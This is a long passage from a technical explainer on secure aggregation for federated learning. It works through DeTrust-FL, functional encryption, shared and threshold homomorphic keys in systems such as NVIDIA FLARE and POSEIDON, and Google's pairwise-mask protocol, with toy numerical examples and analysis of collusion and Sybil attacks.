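If clients' updates stay the same across rounds, the server can solve for one client's update when some combination of the totals cancels all the others, even if no two rounds differ by only one client. For example, suppose successive rounds include clients 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, and the totals are 8, 14 and 12. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice client 2's update.

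One defence, batch partitioning, assigns clients to fixed groups whose members take part only together. Combining rounds can then reveal a group's total but not any one member's contribution. Xu and colleagues adopted this defence, although they describe existing protections against disaggregation as unsuitable for small consortia. With five clients, for example, there can be at most two groups if each needs at least two members.

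### How DeTrust-FL spreads the authority's work

DeTrust-FL has the clients agree on all the weights before training starts. The server proposes a participation matrix with a row for each round and a column for each client. Each entry is the client's weight in that round, or zero if it does not take part. With six clients in three pairs, the matrix for two rounds might be

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

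Each client states the smallest number of participants it will accept in a sum, and the largest of these numbers becomes the threshold for everyone. Each client then checks that the matrix keeps the groups together, that every row meets the threshold, and that its own weights are what it expects. It can accept the matrix, refuse it or suggest different weights for itself. If the server rejects a suggestion, it sets that client's column to zero, which excludes the client from training. The server revises the matrix until everyone agrees.

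Each client then produces a key fragment for every row. Its contribution to the key is $y_i s_i$, but sending that number openly would reveal $s_i$. One solution is for the clients to add masks that sum to zero. In the three-client example, with the weights (1, 1, 1) and the masks 13, 50 and −63, they would send:

- Client 1: 41 + 13 = 54
- Client 2: 77 + 50 = 127, or 27
- Client 3: 62 − 63 = −1, or 99

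The fragments add up to 180, or 80, the same key that the authority would have issued. If one fragment is missing, the other two reveal nothing about the key. Fragments for different weights must not combine into a key, so the masks have to change with the row. The server then cannot tell client 2 that its update will be included while getting the other clients to produce a key that leaves it out. Xu and colleagues call this forced secure aggregation.

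In each training round, the clients in that row train the model, add noise for differential privacy, and encrypt their updates with the round number as the label. Once all their ciphertexts have arrived, the server combines the fragments for that row and decrypts the weighted sum.

### Speed and data volume

The 2019 evaluation of HybridAlpha used a small image network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Compared with earlier cryptographic systems, HybridAlpha reduced training time by 68 percent and data transfer by 92 percent on average, with the same model performance.

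Xu and colleagues also used MNIST in 2022, with five clients, 20 rounds and a network of 1.2 million parameters. They compared DeTrust-FL with HybridAlpha and two systems based on Paillier encryption, an additive homomorphic scheme. One of the Paillier systems requires a threshold number of clients for decryption.

| DeTrust-FL compared with | Training time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Paillier | 70.2% less | 73.6% less |
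| Threshold Paillier | 80.3% less | 82.2% less |
| HybridAlpha | About the same | About the same |

The final model was about as accurate as one trained without protection. In another test, with ten clients and CIFAR10 images, HybridAlpha and DeTrust-FL were slightly more accurate than unprotected training. Xu and colleagues suspected that rounding the parameters had acted as a form of pruning, but left the question open. They ran all the clients on one 32-core machine and did not measure network delay, so the results are little guide to training over slow connections.

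They also reported that DeTrust-FL needs 16.4 percent fewer interactions than HybridAlpha, but their formulas give 111 for DeTrust-FL and 131 for HybridAlpha in this experiment, a reduction of about 15 percent. The 20 saved interactions are the server's requests to the authority, one per round. The formulas do not count the negotiation over the matrix, which requires at least one more exchange with each client.

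The advantage over homomorphic encryption also depends on using Paillier for the comparison. CKKS, a newer scheme, can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026) compared it with decentralised functional encryption, the kind in DeTrust-FL. With functional encryption, each client took more than 3,000 times as long to encrypt as with CKKS, and the server took more than 20 times as long to aggregate and decrypt. The ciphertexts were about 1.9 times as large. The timings exclude key generation. *EFU* (2025) describes one way to reduce the computation: grouping similar model weights into clusters so that clients have fewer numbers to encrypt.

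### The trust that remains

Xu and colleagues claim that DeTrust-FL does not depend on any external trusted party. But when they count interactions, they include a key server that every client contacts once during setup, and in their description of the encryption scheme, a single procedure outputs every client's secret key. If the key server runs that procedure, it can decrypt every update, and DeTrust-FL has replaced the online authority with a one-time dealer.

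Clients can replace an online key authority by generating the keys themselves. In *VFEFL* (2025), they do this by exchanging messages. *SRFed* (2026) also has clients generate the decryption key jointly, but its encryption uses a Paillier modulus $N$, which somebody still has to produce without keeping its factors, as in the Joye-Libert scheme.

The guarantee against collusion given by Xu and colleagues also holds only for a single sum, not across rounds. They state that if the threshold is $t_g$, a server that colludes with fewer than $t_g - 2$ clients cannot infer anyone's update. Within one sum this is correct, because isolating one of $t_g$ participants takes $t_g - 1$ colluders. The example matrix satisfies a threshold of 4, for which the stated limit allows one colluder. However, the server can subtract the first round's total from the second's to estimate the sum for clients 5 and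 6. If client 5 colludes, the server can then estimate client 6's update, so the size of the groups matters as much as the threshold.

That estimate would be exact if the first round's key also worked on the second round's ciphertexts. Xu and colleagues say that each key works only in its own round. In their algorithm listing, however, a fragment depends on the client's secret and the weights, and the round label is not an input. To limit each key to its own round, clients would have to include the label when they make their fragments.

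DeTrust-FL also assumes that clients are honest-but-curious. A malicious client could send a false fragment and make decryption fail, or reject every matrix so that training never starts. *VFEFL* uses verifiable functional encryption to deal with dishonest clients. A server can still isolate a client by altering the model it sends out, and the matrix doesn't prevent this because the agreed weights stay the same.

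Even an honest client can disrupt training by going offline. If client 4 disappears after the clients have agreed on the example matrix, the server has no key for the other participants alone. HybridAlpha's authority could issue one immediately, but in DeTrust-FL the remaining clients would have to agree on a new row and produce new fragments. Until they do, every round that includes client 4 fails. Client 3 would have to sit out too, because its group is incomplete. Such delays might be acceptable for five hospitals, but not for a system that runs on phones.

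### Decentralised schemes that tolerate dropouts

Later designs try to combine the clients' control over the keys with HybridAlpha's tolerance of dropouts. One starting point was *Dynamic Decentralized Functional Encryption* (2020), which lets participants contribute to keys for weighted sums without a central authority. *Lightweight and Dynamic Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Functional Encryption* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds on this line of work. According to Zhang and colleagues, its system lets clients join and drop out and suits devices with little computing power.

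Clients can also prepare for dropouts in advance. In a 2024 scheme by Qian and colleagues, each client splits its secret into shares and gives them to the others, so that the server can recover the secret if the client drops out. Zhang and colleagues criticise this scheme because the clients must exchange messages during setup and cannot change the threshold later without starting again.

In the paper's own scheme, clients choose their keys independently and agree on a threshold $t$ when they encrypt. The server names a set of online clients, and each returns a key fragment for that set. To enforce the threshold, the clients build a polynomial with one factor for each missing client. Decryption requires multiplying this polynomial by $x^t$ and evaluating the product at a secret number $\gamma$. If at least $t$ of the $n$ clients take part, the polynomial has degree at most $n - t$, so the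 product has degree at most $n$. An authority publishes encoded powers of $\gamma$ only up to $\gamma^n$, so the calculation is impossible if fewer than $t$ clients take part. The authority never learns the clients' keys, but the check relies on it to keep $\gamma$ secret or delete it.

The scheme is far too slow for a large model. On a laptop, with 20 clients and a threshold of 10, encrypting one number took 0.39 seconds and decrypting one sum took 7.6 seconds. At that rate, a model with a million parameters would need four and a half days of encryption per client and 88 days of decryption in every round. Qian and colleagues' scheme decrypted a sum in 0.022 seconds, or about six hours for a million sums, but took 6.5 seconds to generate keys, compared with 0.8 seconds for this scheme.

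Another design, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025), moves the trust to a group of aggregators. Each aggregator performs part of the decryption, and clients can verify the result. Clients have to trust that fewer aggregators than the threshold will collude.

A threshold on clients sets a minimum size for each sum but does not limit how many sums the server can get, a problem that HybridAlpha's authority also had to deal with. With 12 clients online and a threshold of 10, the server could request fragments for all 12, then for 11 of them, and subtract one sum from the other to get the remaining client's input. In the scheme by Zhang and colleagues, the fragments do not depend on the round label, so the server could make the two requests in different rounds and apply both keys to the same ciphertexts.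 To prevent this, clients would have to remember which sets they have approved and refuse any request that differs from an earlier one by too few clients.

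## Organisations that share one decryption key

Dealer schemes and functional encryption give the server a key that decrypts only a total. Software for hospitals and banks often uses a simpler arrangement in which all the clients hold the same secret key and the server has no decryption key. The clients encrypt their updates with an additive homomorphic scheme, the server adds the ciphertexts, and each client decrypts the sum. The server never sees the shared model, so it cannot compare totals from different rounds to estimate one client's update.

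### How the server adds updates it cannot read

Most recent systems use lattice-based encryption, which hides a number behind a multiple of the secret key and a small random error. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 10,000, let the secret key $s$ be 123. To encrypt an input $x$, a client picks a random number $a$ and a small error $e$, and sends $a$ together with

$$b = 100x + e - a s .$$

Anyone who knows $s$ can compute $b + as = 100x + e$ and divide by 100 to get approximately $x$. The three clients might produce these values:

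| Client | $x$ | $a$ | $e$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 31 | −1 | 6486 |
| 2 | 5 | 47 | 2 | 4721 |
| 3 | 9 | 63 | 1 | 3152 |
| Sum | 17 | 141 | 2 | 4359 |

The server sees only the columns for $a$ and $b$. It sums each column and returns the totals, 141 and 4359. A client then computes 4359 + 141 × 123 = 21,702, which reduces to 1702, and divides by 100 to get 17.02.

CKKS, the scheme most of these systems use, leaves the small error in the result, which hardly matters for model training. BFV, an exact scheme, rounds the error away. Both use polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of single numbers, so nobody can find the key by trying every value.

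### Who creates and holds the key in NVIDIA FLARE

FLARE is NVIDIA's open-source framework for federated learning. A project administrator runs a provisioning tool that produces a startup kit for each participant, with the certificates and private key it needs to connect. For encrypted training, the HEBuilder component adds the homomorphic keys. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* shows that HEBuilder creates one set of keys per run and writes the same secret key into every client's kit. The server's file contains neither the public nor the secret key, because the server doesn't need them to add ciphertexts.

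HEBuilder puts no homomorphic keys in the kits for administrators' accounts, according to NVIDIA's provisioning guide. But whoever runs the tool has every client's kit on one machine, so the clients must trust them as a key dealer.

In FLARE 2.8.0, NVIDIA added *Distributed Provisioning*, which avoids part of this trust because each site generates its own private key and the administrator only signs a certificate for it. This workflow does not directly support homomorphic encryption, which needs matching settings at every site. A federation that uses it to hide updates from the server must use the central tool, and the administrator then also generates the private keys that sites use to prove their identity.

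IBM's now-deprecated federated learning product used a similar arrangement with a shorter-lived key. IBM's *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy* describes software that generates a new key pair for each experiment and automatically distributes it to the participants. The aggregator does not receive the private key.

A project can use FLARE without encrypting its updates. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) trained a model across five simulated banks without homomorphic encryption or any other secure aggregation, so the server could read every update. Administrators generated startup kits with credentials and certificates in the FLARE Dashboard and sent them to the institutions.

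Each simulated bank added noise during its own training, which provided some protection through differential privacy. After 100 rounds, the F1 score, which balances missed fraud against false alarms, fell from 0.920 without noise to 0.879 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 0.791 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The guarantee covers one transaction record at a time, so a customer with many transactions has weaker protection. All the data were synthetic, and Roth and colleagues assumed honest participants. They proposed secure aggregation as the next step to address that assumption, but it would not stop a malicious bank from submitting false updates.

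### What one leaked key exposes

If client 1 gives the server the key 123, the server can decrypt client 2's ciphertext as easily as the sum: 4721 + 47 × 123 = 10,502, which reduces to 502 and gives 5. The server can also decrypt every other client's ciphertexts from every round that uses that key. Under aggregator obliviousness, the server and client 1 would together learn only the sum of the other clients' inputs. For this reason, Mansouri and colleagues ruled out schemes in which clients encrypt with the same key.

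Even without collusion, an intruder who copies the key from one hospital and the stored ciphertexts from the server can read everything, so the group is only as secure as its least secure member. If each of 20 hospitals had an independent 2 percent chance of losing the key to an intruder in a given year, the chance of at least one losing it would be about 33 percent.

Clients can also read one another's updates if they obtain the ciphertexts. In *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE*, Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) encrypted the statistics that clients exchange to train decision trees, and wrote that each client would learn only the combined statistics. This holds only if the server sends clients just the sum, because client 1 could decrypt client 2's ciphertext if the server sent that instead.

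An administrator can replace a leaked key by running the provisioning tool again, but this protects only future updates. The old key still decrypts the old ciphertexts, and nobody can force the server, or a thief with its backups, to delete them. The encrypted connections between clients and server do not help, because the server removes that layer of encryption when a message arrives. Using a new key for each experiment, as IBM's product does, limits the exposure to one experiment. A new key for each round would limit it further, but clients would have to distribute keys much more often.

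### Measured costs of the shared key

NVIDIA measured the overhead of homomorphic encryption in Clara Train 4.0, its earlier software for medical imaging. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* reports tests in which two, four and eight clients trained a network to outline the spleen in CT scans.

| Encrypted part of the model | Message size | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
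| None | 19 MB | – |
| Three layers | 43 MB | 0.3–5.0% |
| All convolutional layers | 272 MB | 17.6–22.1% |
| Everything | 283 MB | 15.7–20.1% |

Encryption had no consistent effect on accuracy. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, was between 0.943 and 0.956 without encryption and between 0.946 and 0.963 with everything encrypted. Encrypting only three layers adds much less overhead, but the server can then read the other layers.

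The fifteenfold growth in message size comes from the default settings. Each ciphertext holds 4,096 parameters, which would take up 16 kilobytes unencrypted. The ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 8,192 coefficients each, and the software stores every coefficient as two 8-byte numbers, for a total of 256 kilobytes. The clients and the server ran on the same machine in this test, so the training times do not include the delay on a slow network. At 10 megabytes per second, an encrypted upload would take 28 seconds instead of 2.

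Encryption adds more computation when organisations hold different information about the same people. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) describes a doctoral thesis that used about 21,800 heart recordings divided among simulated hospitals. Encryption added roughly 30 percent to the computation when each hospital had different patients. The overhead rose to about 450 percent when the hospitals held different measurements of the same patients, and to 1,200 percent in the most complicated arrangement.

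### Splitting the key among the clients

Threshold encryption removes the shared secret key. In the version that Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, describe, each client $i$ picks its own secret $s_i$. All clients use the same public random number $p$, and each publishes

$$P_i = -s_i p + e_i ,$$

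where $e_i$ is a small error that hides $s_i$. Adding these values gives a public key $P = -sp + e$ for the combined secret $s = s_1 + s_2 + s_3$, although nobody ever computes $s$. To encrypt, a client picks a small random number $u$ and two more errors, $e'$ and $e''$, and sends

$$a = up + e'', \qquad b = 100x + uP + e' .$$

As before, $b + as$ is $100x$ plus a small error, and the server can add ciphertexts from different clients.

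Suppose the clients' secrets are 40, 50 and 33, which again add up to 123. To decrypt the sum from the earlier table, each client multiplies 141 by its own secret, giving partial decryptions of 5640, 7050 and 4653. Adding these to 4359 gives 21,702, which reduces to 1702, so the result is 17.02. Even if clients 1 and 3 collude with the server, they cannot decrypt client 2's ciphertext without its secret, 50.

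But they can trick client 2 into helping them. The server can send out client 2's own ciphertext, disguised by adding an encryption of zero, and ask for partial decryptions of this instead of the sum. The clients see only random-looking numbers, so they have to trust the server to submit the right ciphertext unless they download all the ciphertexts and check the addition themselves. With ten clients and messages of 283 megabytes, each client would download about 2.8 gigabytes per round.

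Threshold decryption also needs a second exchange in every round. A partial decryption is about half the size of a ciphertext, so a client that uploads 283 megabytes under a shared key would upload about 425 megabytes with threshold decryption.

### Threshold Paillier and POSEIDON

In 2019, Truex and colleagues combined threshold decryption with differential privacy. Their system uses Paillier encryption, in which a ciphertext has the form

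$$c = (1 + xN)\, r^N \bmod N^2$$

for a random number $r$. Multiplying ciphertexts adds the inputs. Raising the product to a secret exponent $d$ removes the random factor and leaves $1 + N\sum_i x_i$. For $N = 35$, one such exponent is 456. If three clients hold 100, 200 and 156, each can raise the ciphertext to its own share of the exponent, and multiplying the results is the same as raising the ciphertext to 456. For inputs that sum to 17, the result is 596, which gives 17 as in the Joye-Libert example.

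A variant of Shamir's secret sharing lets a chosen number of clients decrypt without the rest. Truex and colleagues set this threshold just above the number of clients that might collude. Because the server sees only the sum, ten clients can each add a tenth of the noise variance that differential privacy requires. Without encryption, each would have to add all of it.

The figures in the 2022 comparison with DeTrust-FL imply that threshold Paillier took about 50 percent more training time and sent almost 50 percent more data than ordinary Paillier. Threshold Paillier also needs either a trusted dealer or a slow joint protocol among the clients to create $N$ and the shares of $d$.

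POSEIDON, which Sav and colleagues published in 2021, uses a multiparty version of CKKS and keeps the model encrypted throughout training. The clients calculate their updates on the encrypted model, so even they see no intermediate totals that could reveal one another's data. The design protects against honest-but-curious participants even if all but one collude. With ten participants, it took less than two hours to train a three-layer network on the 60,000 images of MNIST, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes without encryption.

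Multiparty CKKS is still in use. *Bridging Local and Federated Data Normalization in Federated Learning* (2025) applies it to data preparation and requires partial decryptions from all participants. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning a model in a single round, requires them from only a quorum of clients.

### Why partial decryptions need extra noise

The partial decryptions in the toy example are unsafe to send. Everyone knows 141, so anyone who sees client 1's 5640 can divide by 141 and get the client's secret, 40. Each client must therefore add noise to its partial decryption before sending it, which cryptographers call smudging.

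The decrypted total can also reveal the key. If the server sees the unrounded result, 1702, it can subtract its own 4359 to get 7343 modulo 10,000, then divide by 141 modulo 10,000 to get 123. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that such attacks work against common CKKS software, because CKKS leaves the encryption error in its results. BFV would output exactly 17, which does not reveal the 1702, but in a threshold version whoever combines the partial decryptions sees the number before rounding. The server might also be able to compute a shared key if a client sent the decrypted CKKS model back to it at full precision.

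The smudging noise has to be large, because an attacker who gets the same ciphertext decrypted many times can average out a small amount. If the noise is typically around 1,000, the average of 10,000 decryptions is off by only about 10. The noise also has to hide the error already in the ciphertext, $ue + e' + e''s$, because that error depends on the secret key.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues therefore recommend noise with a very large variance. In a follow-up study, *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026), they say strong security requires increasing the variance by a factor of $2^{128}$ or more. The ciphertexts then need more bits per coefficient to leave room for the noise, which can easily double the amount of data sent.

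*HE-OFT* uses far less noise, only eight times that of a fresh ciphertext, which is the value in its encryption library's tests. With a quorum of ten, an attacker could recover the key after about 500,000 repeated decryptions, which is of the same order as the system's query budgets. Allowing twice as many decryptions requires $\sqrt{2}$ times as much noise, or half a bit more per coefficient. Once the clients use up the budget, they must generate new keys.

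In a follow-up study, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid the large noise. Each client encrypts with its own secret key instead of a common public key, and the clients track the encryption errors and cancel them during decryption, so a small amount of fresh noise is enough. The proof covers an honest-but-curious server that colludes with all but one of the clients. The protocol can only compute averages, whereas ordinary threshold schemes could also compute a median, which limits the influence of malicious clients.

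### When a key holder is absent

A client that drops out before uploading does little harm in the shared-key and threshold systems, because the server can add the ciphertexts it has. But if client 2 does not send its 7050 during decryption, the other values add up to 4359 + 5640 + 4653 = 14,652, which is 4652 modulo 10,000, and the clients get 46.52 instead of 17.02.

When all clients share one decryption key, any one of them can decrypt the sum or help the server read every update. If a scheme instead requires $t$ clients to decrypt, reading the updates also takes $t$ colluding clients. If 20 hospitals are each offline 5 percent of the time, independently, a scheme that needs all of them would work in only 36 percent of rounds. A threshold of ten would almost never fail, but ten hospitals could then read the updates of the other ten.

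The server can keep the encrypted sum until an absent client returns, so a short outage only delays the round. If decryption needs every client and one permanently loses its secret, the others have to create a new key and encrypt their updates again. Clients that come and go would have to repeat the setup every round, which Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider feasible if the clients' devices are powerful enough. Systems for large numbers of phones instead give the decryption shares to a small committee.

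## Pairwise masks and the public key directory they rely on

Phones drop out too often for a scheme that needs every key holder, and each round involves a different group of phones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol designed at Google for this setting. It has one server and no key dealer, because the clients create all the keys themselves.

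### Masks that cancel in pairs

The masks work like the pairwise numbers that clients can use to generate zero-sum keys: in each pair, one client adds the mask to its input and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 25, and clients 2 and 3 share 70. Modulo 100, they send:

- Client 1: 3 + 40 + 25 = 68
- Client 2: 5 − 40 + 70 = 35
- Client 3: 9 − 25 − 70 = −86, or 14

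The server adds these and gets 117, which reduces to 17. It needs no key of its own, and without the masks it can learn only the sum of the three numbers.

A mask has to be as long as the update, so sending one to every other client would take far too much bandwidth. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed through Diffie-Hellman key exchange, with the server forwarding the public keys. A pseudorandom generator then stretches the seed into a full-length mask.

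### A second mask against false dropouts

If client 3 drops out before sending its number, the server gets 68 + 35 = 103, which reduces to 3, although the other two inputs sum to 8, because the masks 25 and 70 are still in the total. The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for those masks, but either might drop out before answering, which would leave more masks to recover. A 2011 smart-metering scheme by Ács and Castelluccia, the closest forerunner of this protocol, had such a recovery step and could not continue if any participant dropped out during that step.

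Bonawitz and colleagues used Shamir's secret sharing to solve this. Before sending its masked input, each client splits its private Diffie-Hellman key into shares and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares are enough to recover the key. The server can therefore rebuild client 3's private key, combine it with the public keys of clients 1 and 2, and recompute both masks. Subtracting 95 from 103 leaves 8.

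The recovery step also lets a malicious server learn a client's input. The server can receive 14 from client 3, report that client 3 has dropped out, and collect the shares of client 3's key. It then computes 14 + 95 = 109, which is 9 modulo 100, and 9 is client 3's input. An honest server could also learn an input by accident if a slow phone's message arrived after the recovery.

Each client therefore adds a second mask, which it generates from a private random seed, and splits this seed into shares as well. The server collects shares of the private seed for every client that survives, and shares of the Diffie-Hellman key for every client that drops out. If all three clients survive and their private masks are 11, 36 and 52, they send 79, 71 and 66, which add up to 216. The server subtracts the private masks, 11 + 36 + 52 = 99, and gets 117, which is 17 modulo 100.

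Honest clients never reveal both kinds of share for the same client. If the server now claims that client 3 has dropped out, it can compute 66 + 95 = 161, which is 61 modulo 100, but the private mask of 52 still hides the 9.

### The protocol round by round

The full protocol has five rounds of messages, which Bonawitz and colleagues number from 0:

- **Round 0, keys.** Each client creates one key pair for masking and another for encrypting shares. It signs both public keys and sends them to the server, which forwards the list to everyone.
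- **Round 1, shares.** Each client checks the signatures and picks its private seed. It splits the seed and its masking key into shares, encrypts them for the other clients, and sends them through the server.
- **Round 2, masked updates.** Each client adds its masks to its update and uploads the result. The pairwise masks cover only clients that completed round 1.
- **Round 3, agreement.** The server sends out a list of the clients whose updates arrived. Each client signs the list if it has at least $t$ names.
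- **Round 4, unmasking.** Each client checks that at least $t$ clients signed the same list. It then sends a share of the private seed for every client on the list, and a share of the masking key for every client that left after round 1. The server needs replies from at least $t$ clients.

If the server is only honest-but-curious, the clients can leave out the signatures and round 3.

### How many clients can collude

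A malicious server can tell some clients that a particular client survived and tell others that it dropped out. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) points out that signatures alone don't prevent this, because they prove who sent a message but not that everyone has the same list of dropouts.

Let $n$ be the number of clients and $m$ the number that collude with the server. To remove both masks from one client's update, the server needs $t$ shares of the private seed and $t$ shares of the masking key, or $2t$ in total. Each of the $n-m$ honest clients reveals at most one share, while each colluding client reveals two. The server can get at most

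$$(n-m) + 2m = n + m$$

shares, so at least one of the masks stays out of reach if $n + m < 2t$.

With ten clients, three colluders and a threshold of seven, the server can get 13 shares but needs 14. At a threshold of six, it would need only 12. The three colluders would supply three shares of each kind, and the server could get the rest by telling three honest clients that the victim survived and another three that it didn't.

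The same condition ensures that the clients agree on one list. Colluders can sign two different lists, but honest clients sign only one, so two lists cannot both get $t$ signatures.

Without this agreement, the server could still reduce the number of inputs in the sum. With ten clients and a threshold of seven, each list may leave out three clients. If the seven honest clients received different lists, they could reveal up to 21 shares of masking keys. The three colluding clients supply three shares of each key, so the server needs only four more to rebuild it. It could then rebuild the keys of five honest clients and learn the sum of the other two clients' inputs. When everyone uses the same list of at least seven survivors, the sum includes at least four honest clients.

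A higher threshold allows more collusion but fewer dropouts. For ten clients, the condition gives these limits:

| Threshold | Colluding clients allowed | Dropouts allowed | Honest inputs in the sum, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The last column assumes the largest permitted number of colluders. A colluder that stops responding also counts as a dropout. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest a threshold just above two thirds of the clients, which tolerates slightly less than a third colluding and slightly less than a third dropping out. Against an honest-but-curious server, the protocol protects privacy if fewer than $t$ clients collude, because the server requests only one kind of share per client. A threshold of seven then protects against six colluders instead of three.

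These guarantees cover privacy only, so a malicious client can still make the round fail by sending bad shares.

### Fake clients and the directory

The threshold argument replaces trust in a dealer with trust that enough clients are honest. It also assumes that the names on the signed list belong to separate clients, which the public key infrastructure (PKI) is responsible for ensuring.

Without a PKI, the server can make two public keys itself and send them to client 3 as those of clients 1 and 2. It then knows the masks 25 and 70. It also receives all the shares of client 3's private seed, so it can compute the private mask, 52. From the masked input, 66, it recovers client 3's input as 66 + 95 − 52 = 109, which is 9 modulo 100. Bonawitz and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, and their proof against a malicious server assumes a directory that prevents it. Clients register their signing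 keys there in advance, and nobody can register a key under someone else's name.

Such a directory stops the server from impersonating client 1, but a server that controls registration can still enrol fake clients with valid signatures. If nine of the ten clients in a round are fake, the condition requires a threshold of ten, but the sum contains only one honest input whatever the threshold.

Later designs have mostly kept the assumption. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) assumes either a PKI or a server that behaves honestly while it distributes the keys, an alternative that Bonawitz and colleagues had also offered. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) allows the server to deviate from the protocol in any way except by simulating clients, and leaves that problem to a PKI. *STAR* (2021), which collects measurements that enough clients have in common,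 treats Sybil attacks as unavoidable. It limits the time in which they can happen and relies on outside defences such as certified identities.

Key transparency would help with part of the problem. The directory's operator publishes every key in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Clients can check their own entries, and auditors can check that everyone sees the same log, so a server that replaced client 1's key would risk detection. But fake clients' keys can be added like any others, so auditors could spot a suspicious burst of registrations in the log without being able to tell which clients are real.

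Device attestation makes fake clients more expensive. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the key comes from a genuine device, so an attacker needs a separate phone, or a compromised chip, for each identity. To control every client except the victim in a round of 500, the server would need 499 phones. At $100 each, they would cost about $50,000, and the server could reuse them against the next victim. This would deter some attackers, but probably not a large company or a government. Clients also have to trust the manufacturer that certifies the chips, so attestation adds little protection if the same company runs the server.

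Either defence works much better if the server cannot choose who takes part. If a round draws 500 clients at random from a directory of a million, an attacker with 499 phones in the directory would have an average of 0.25 phones in the round. The clients would need a way to check that the draw was random.

### What the 2017 protocol costs

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from making each entry 26 bits long to leave room for the sum, which enlarges the update from 2.1 to 3.4 megabytes. Keys and shares add 0.23 megabytes. With 16,384 clients, keys and shares grow to 3.7 megabytes, and each client transfers 3.62 times as much data as it would without protection.

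Masks suit large updates because the keys and shares don't grow with the size of the update. With a thousand clients and the ten million entries used in the Joye-Libert example, each client would transfer about 33 megabytes, half the size of the packed Joye-Libert ciphertexts.

The server's work depends mainly on dropouts. Bonawitz and colleagues measured it on one processor thread, with updates of 100,000 entries:

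| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 5 s | 181 s | 414 s |

For each missing client, the server has to recompute the mask that client shared with each survivor. If 100 of 1,000 clients leave, the server recomputes 90,000 full-length pairwise masks, compared with 900 private masks for the survivors. The time grows with the length of the update, so an update with ten million entries would take about five hours on one thread if 10 percent of clients dropped out. The server can divide its work among many machines, but a phone has to compute its own masks alone. In the test with 1,000 clients, each client needed 1.7 seconds, which implies almost three minutes for ten million entries, even on a workstation.

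In a test between distant data centres, a round with 1,000 clients took 28 seconds and each client transferred 1.15 megabytes. Fewer than 1 percent of the clients failed, and data centres have much better connections than phones.

All these measurements are for the honest-but-curious version. Bonawitz and colleagues expected the signatures and the agreement round to add little overhead. Assuming 64 bytes per signature, each of 1,000 clients would download about 128 kilobytes more, which is small next to a multi-megabyte update. Phones can also drop out during the extra round, and the protocol tolerates fewer colluders at the same threshold.

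Masking reduces the model's accuracy only through the rounding of updates. It also lets clients share the noise for differential privacy, as in the threshold Paillier system. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, with groups of 1,024, the noise in the average is 32 times smaller (the square root of 1,024) than when each client protects its own update.

Clients have to repeat the key exchange in every training round, because a server that has rebuilt a client's masking key after a dropout can compute that client's pairwise masks in any other round that uses the same key. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) is designed for many consecutive rounds, and *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) reduces the client's part to a single message.

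### Sharing masks with fewer clients

Most of the overhead in a large group comes from every client sharing a mask with every other. In 2020, Bell, Bonawitz and others at Google published a version in which each client shares masks with only $k$ neighbours, where $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Other researchers usually call it SecAgg+.

The masks still cancel in the total, but a poor choice of neighbours can expose subtotals. Suppose client 1 shares a mask only with client 2, and client 3 only with client 4. The server could add the masked numbers from clients 1 and 2 and learn their subtotal. Dropouts can split a group in the same way, and a malicious server that knows who shares masks could choose dropouts that cause such a split. Bonawitz and colleagues noted this danger in 2017 and left sparse connections to future work.

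SecAgg+ picks each client's neighbours at random. *FED-$\chi^2$* (2021), which uses SecAgg+ for a statistical test, describes how the honest-but-curious version builds the graph. The server starts with a fixed pattern that gives every position $k$ neighbours, then assigns the clients to positions at random. With enough neighbours, the clients that remain after dropouts are very likely to stay connected.

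Clients also give shares only to their neighbours, so the threshold condition applies to each neighbourhood. If $k$ neighbours hold a client's shares and $m$ of them collude, the condition is $k + m < 2t$. Even if few clients collude overall, a client could have too many of them as neighbours, so the neighbourhoods must be large enough to make this extremely unlikely to happen to any client.

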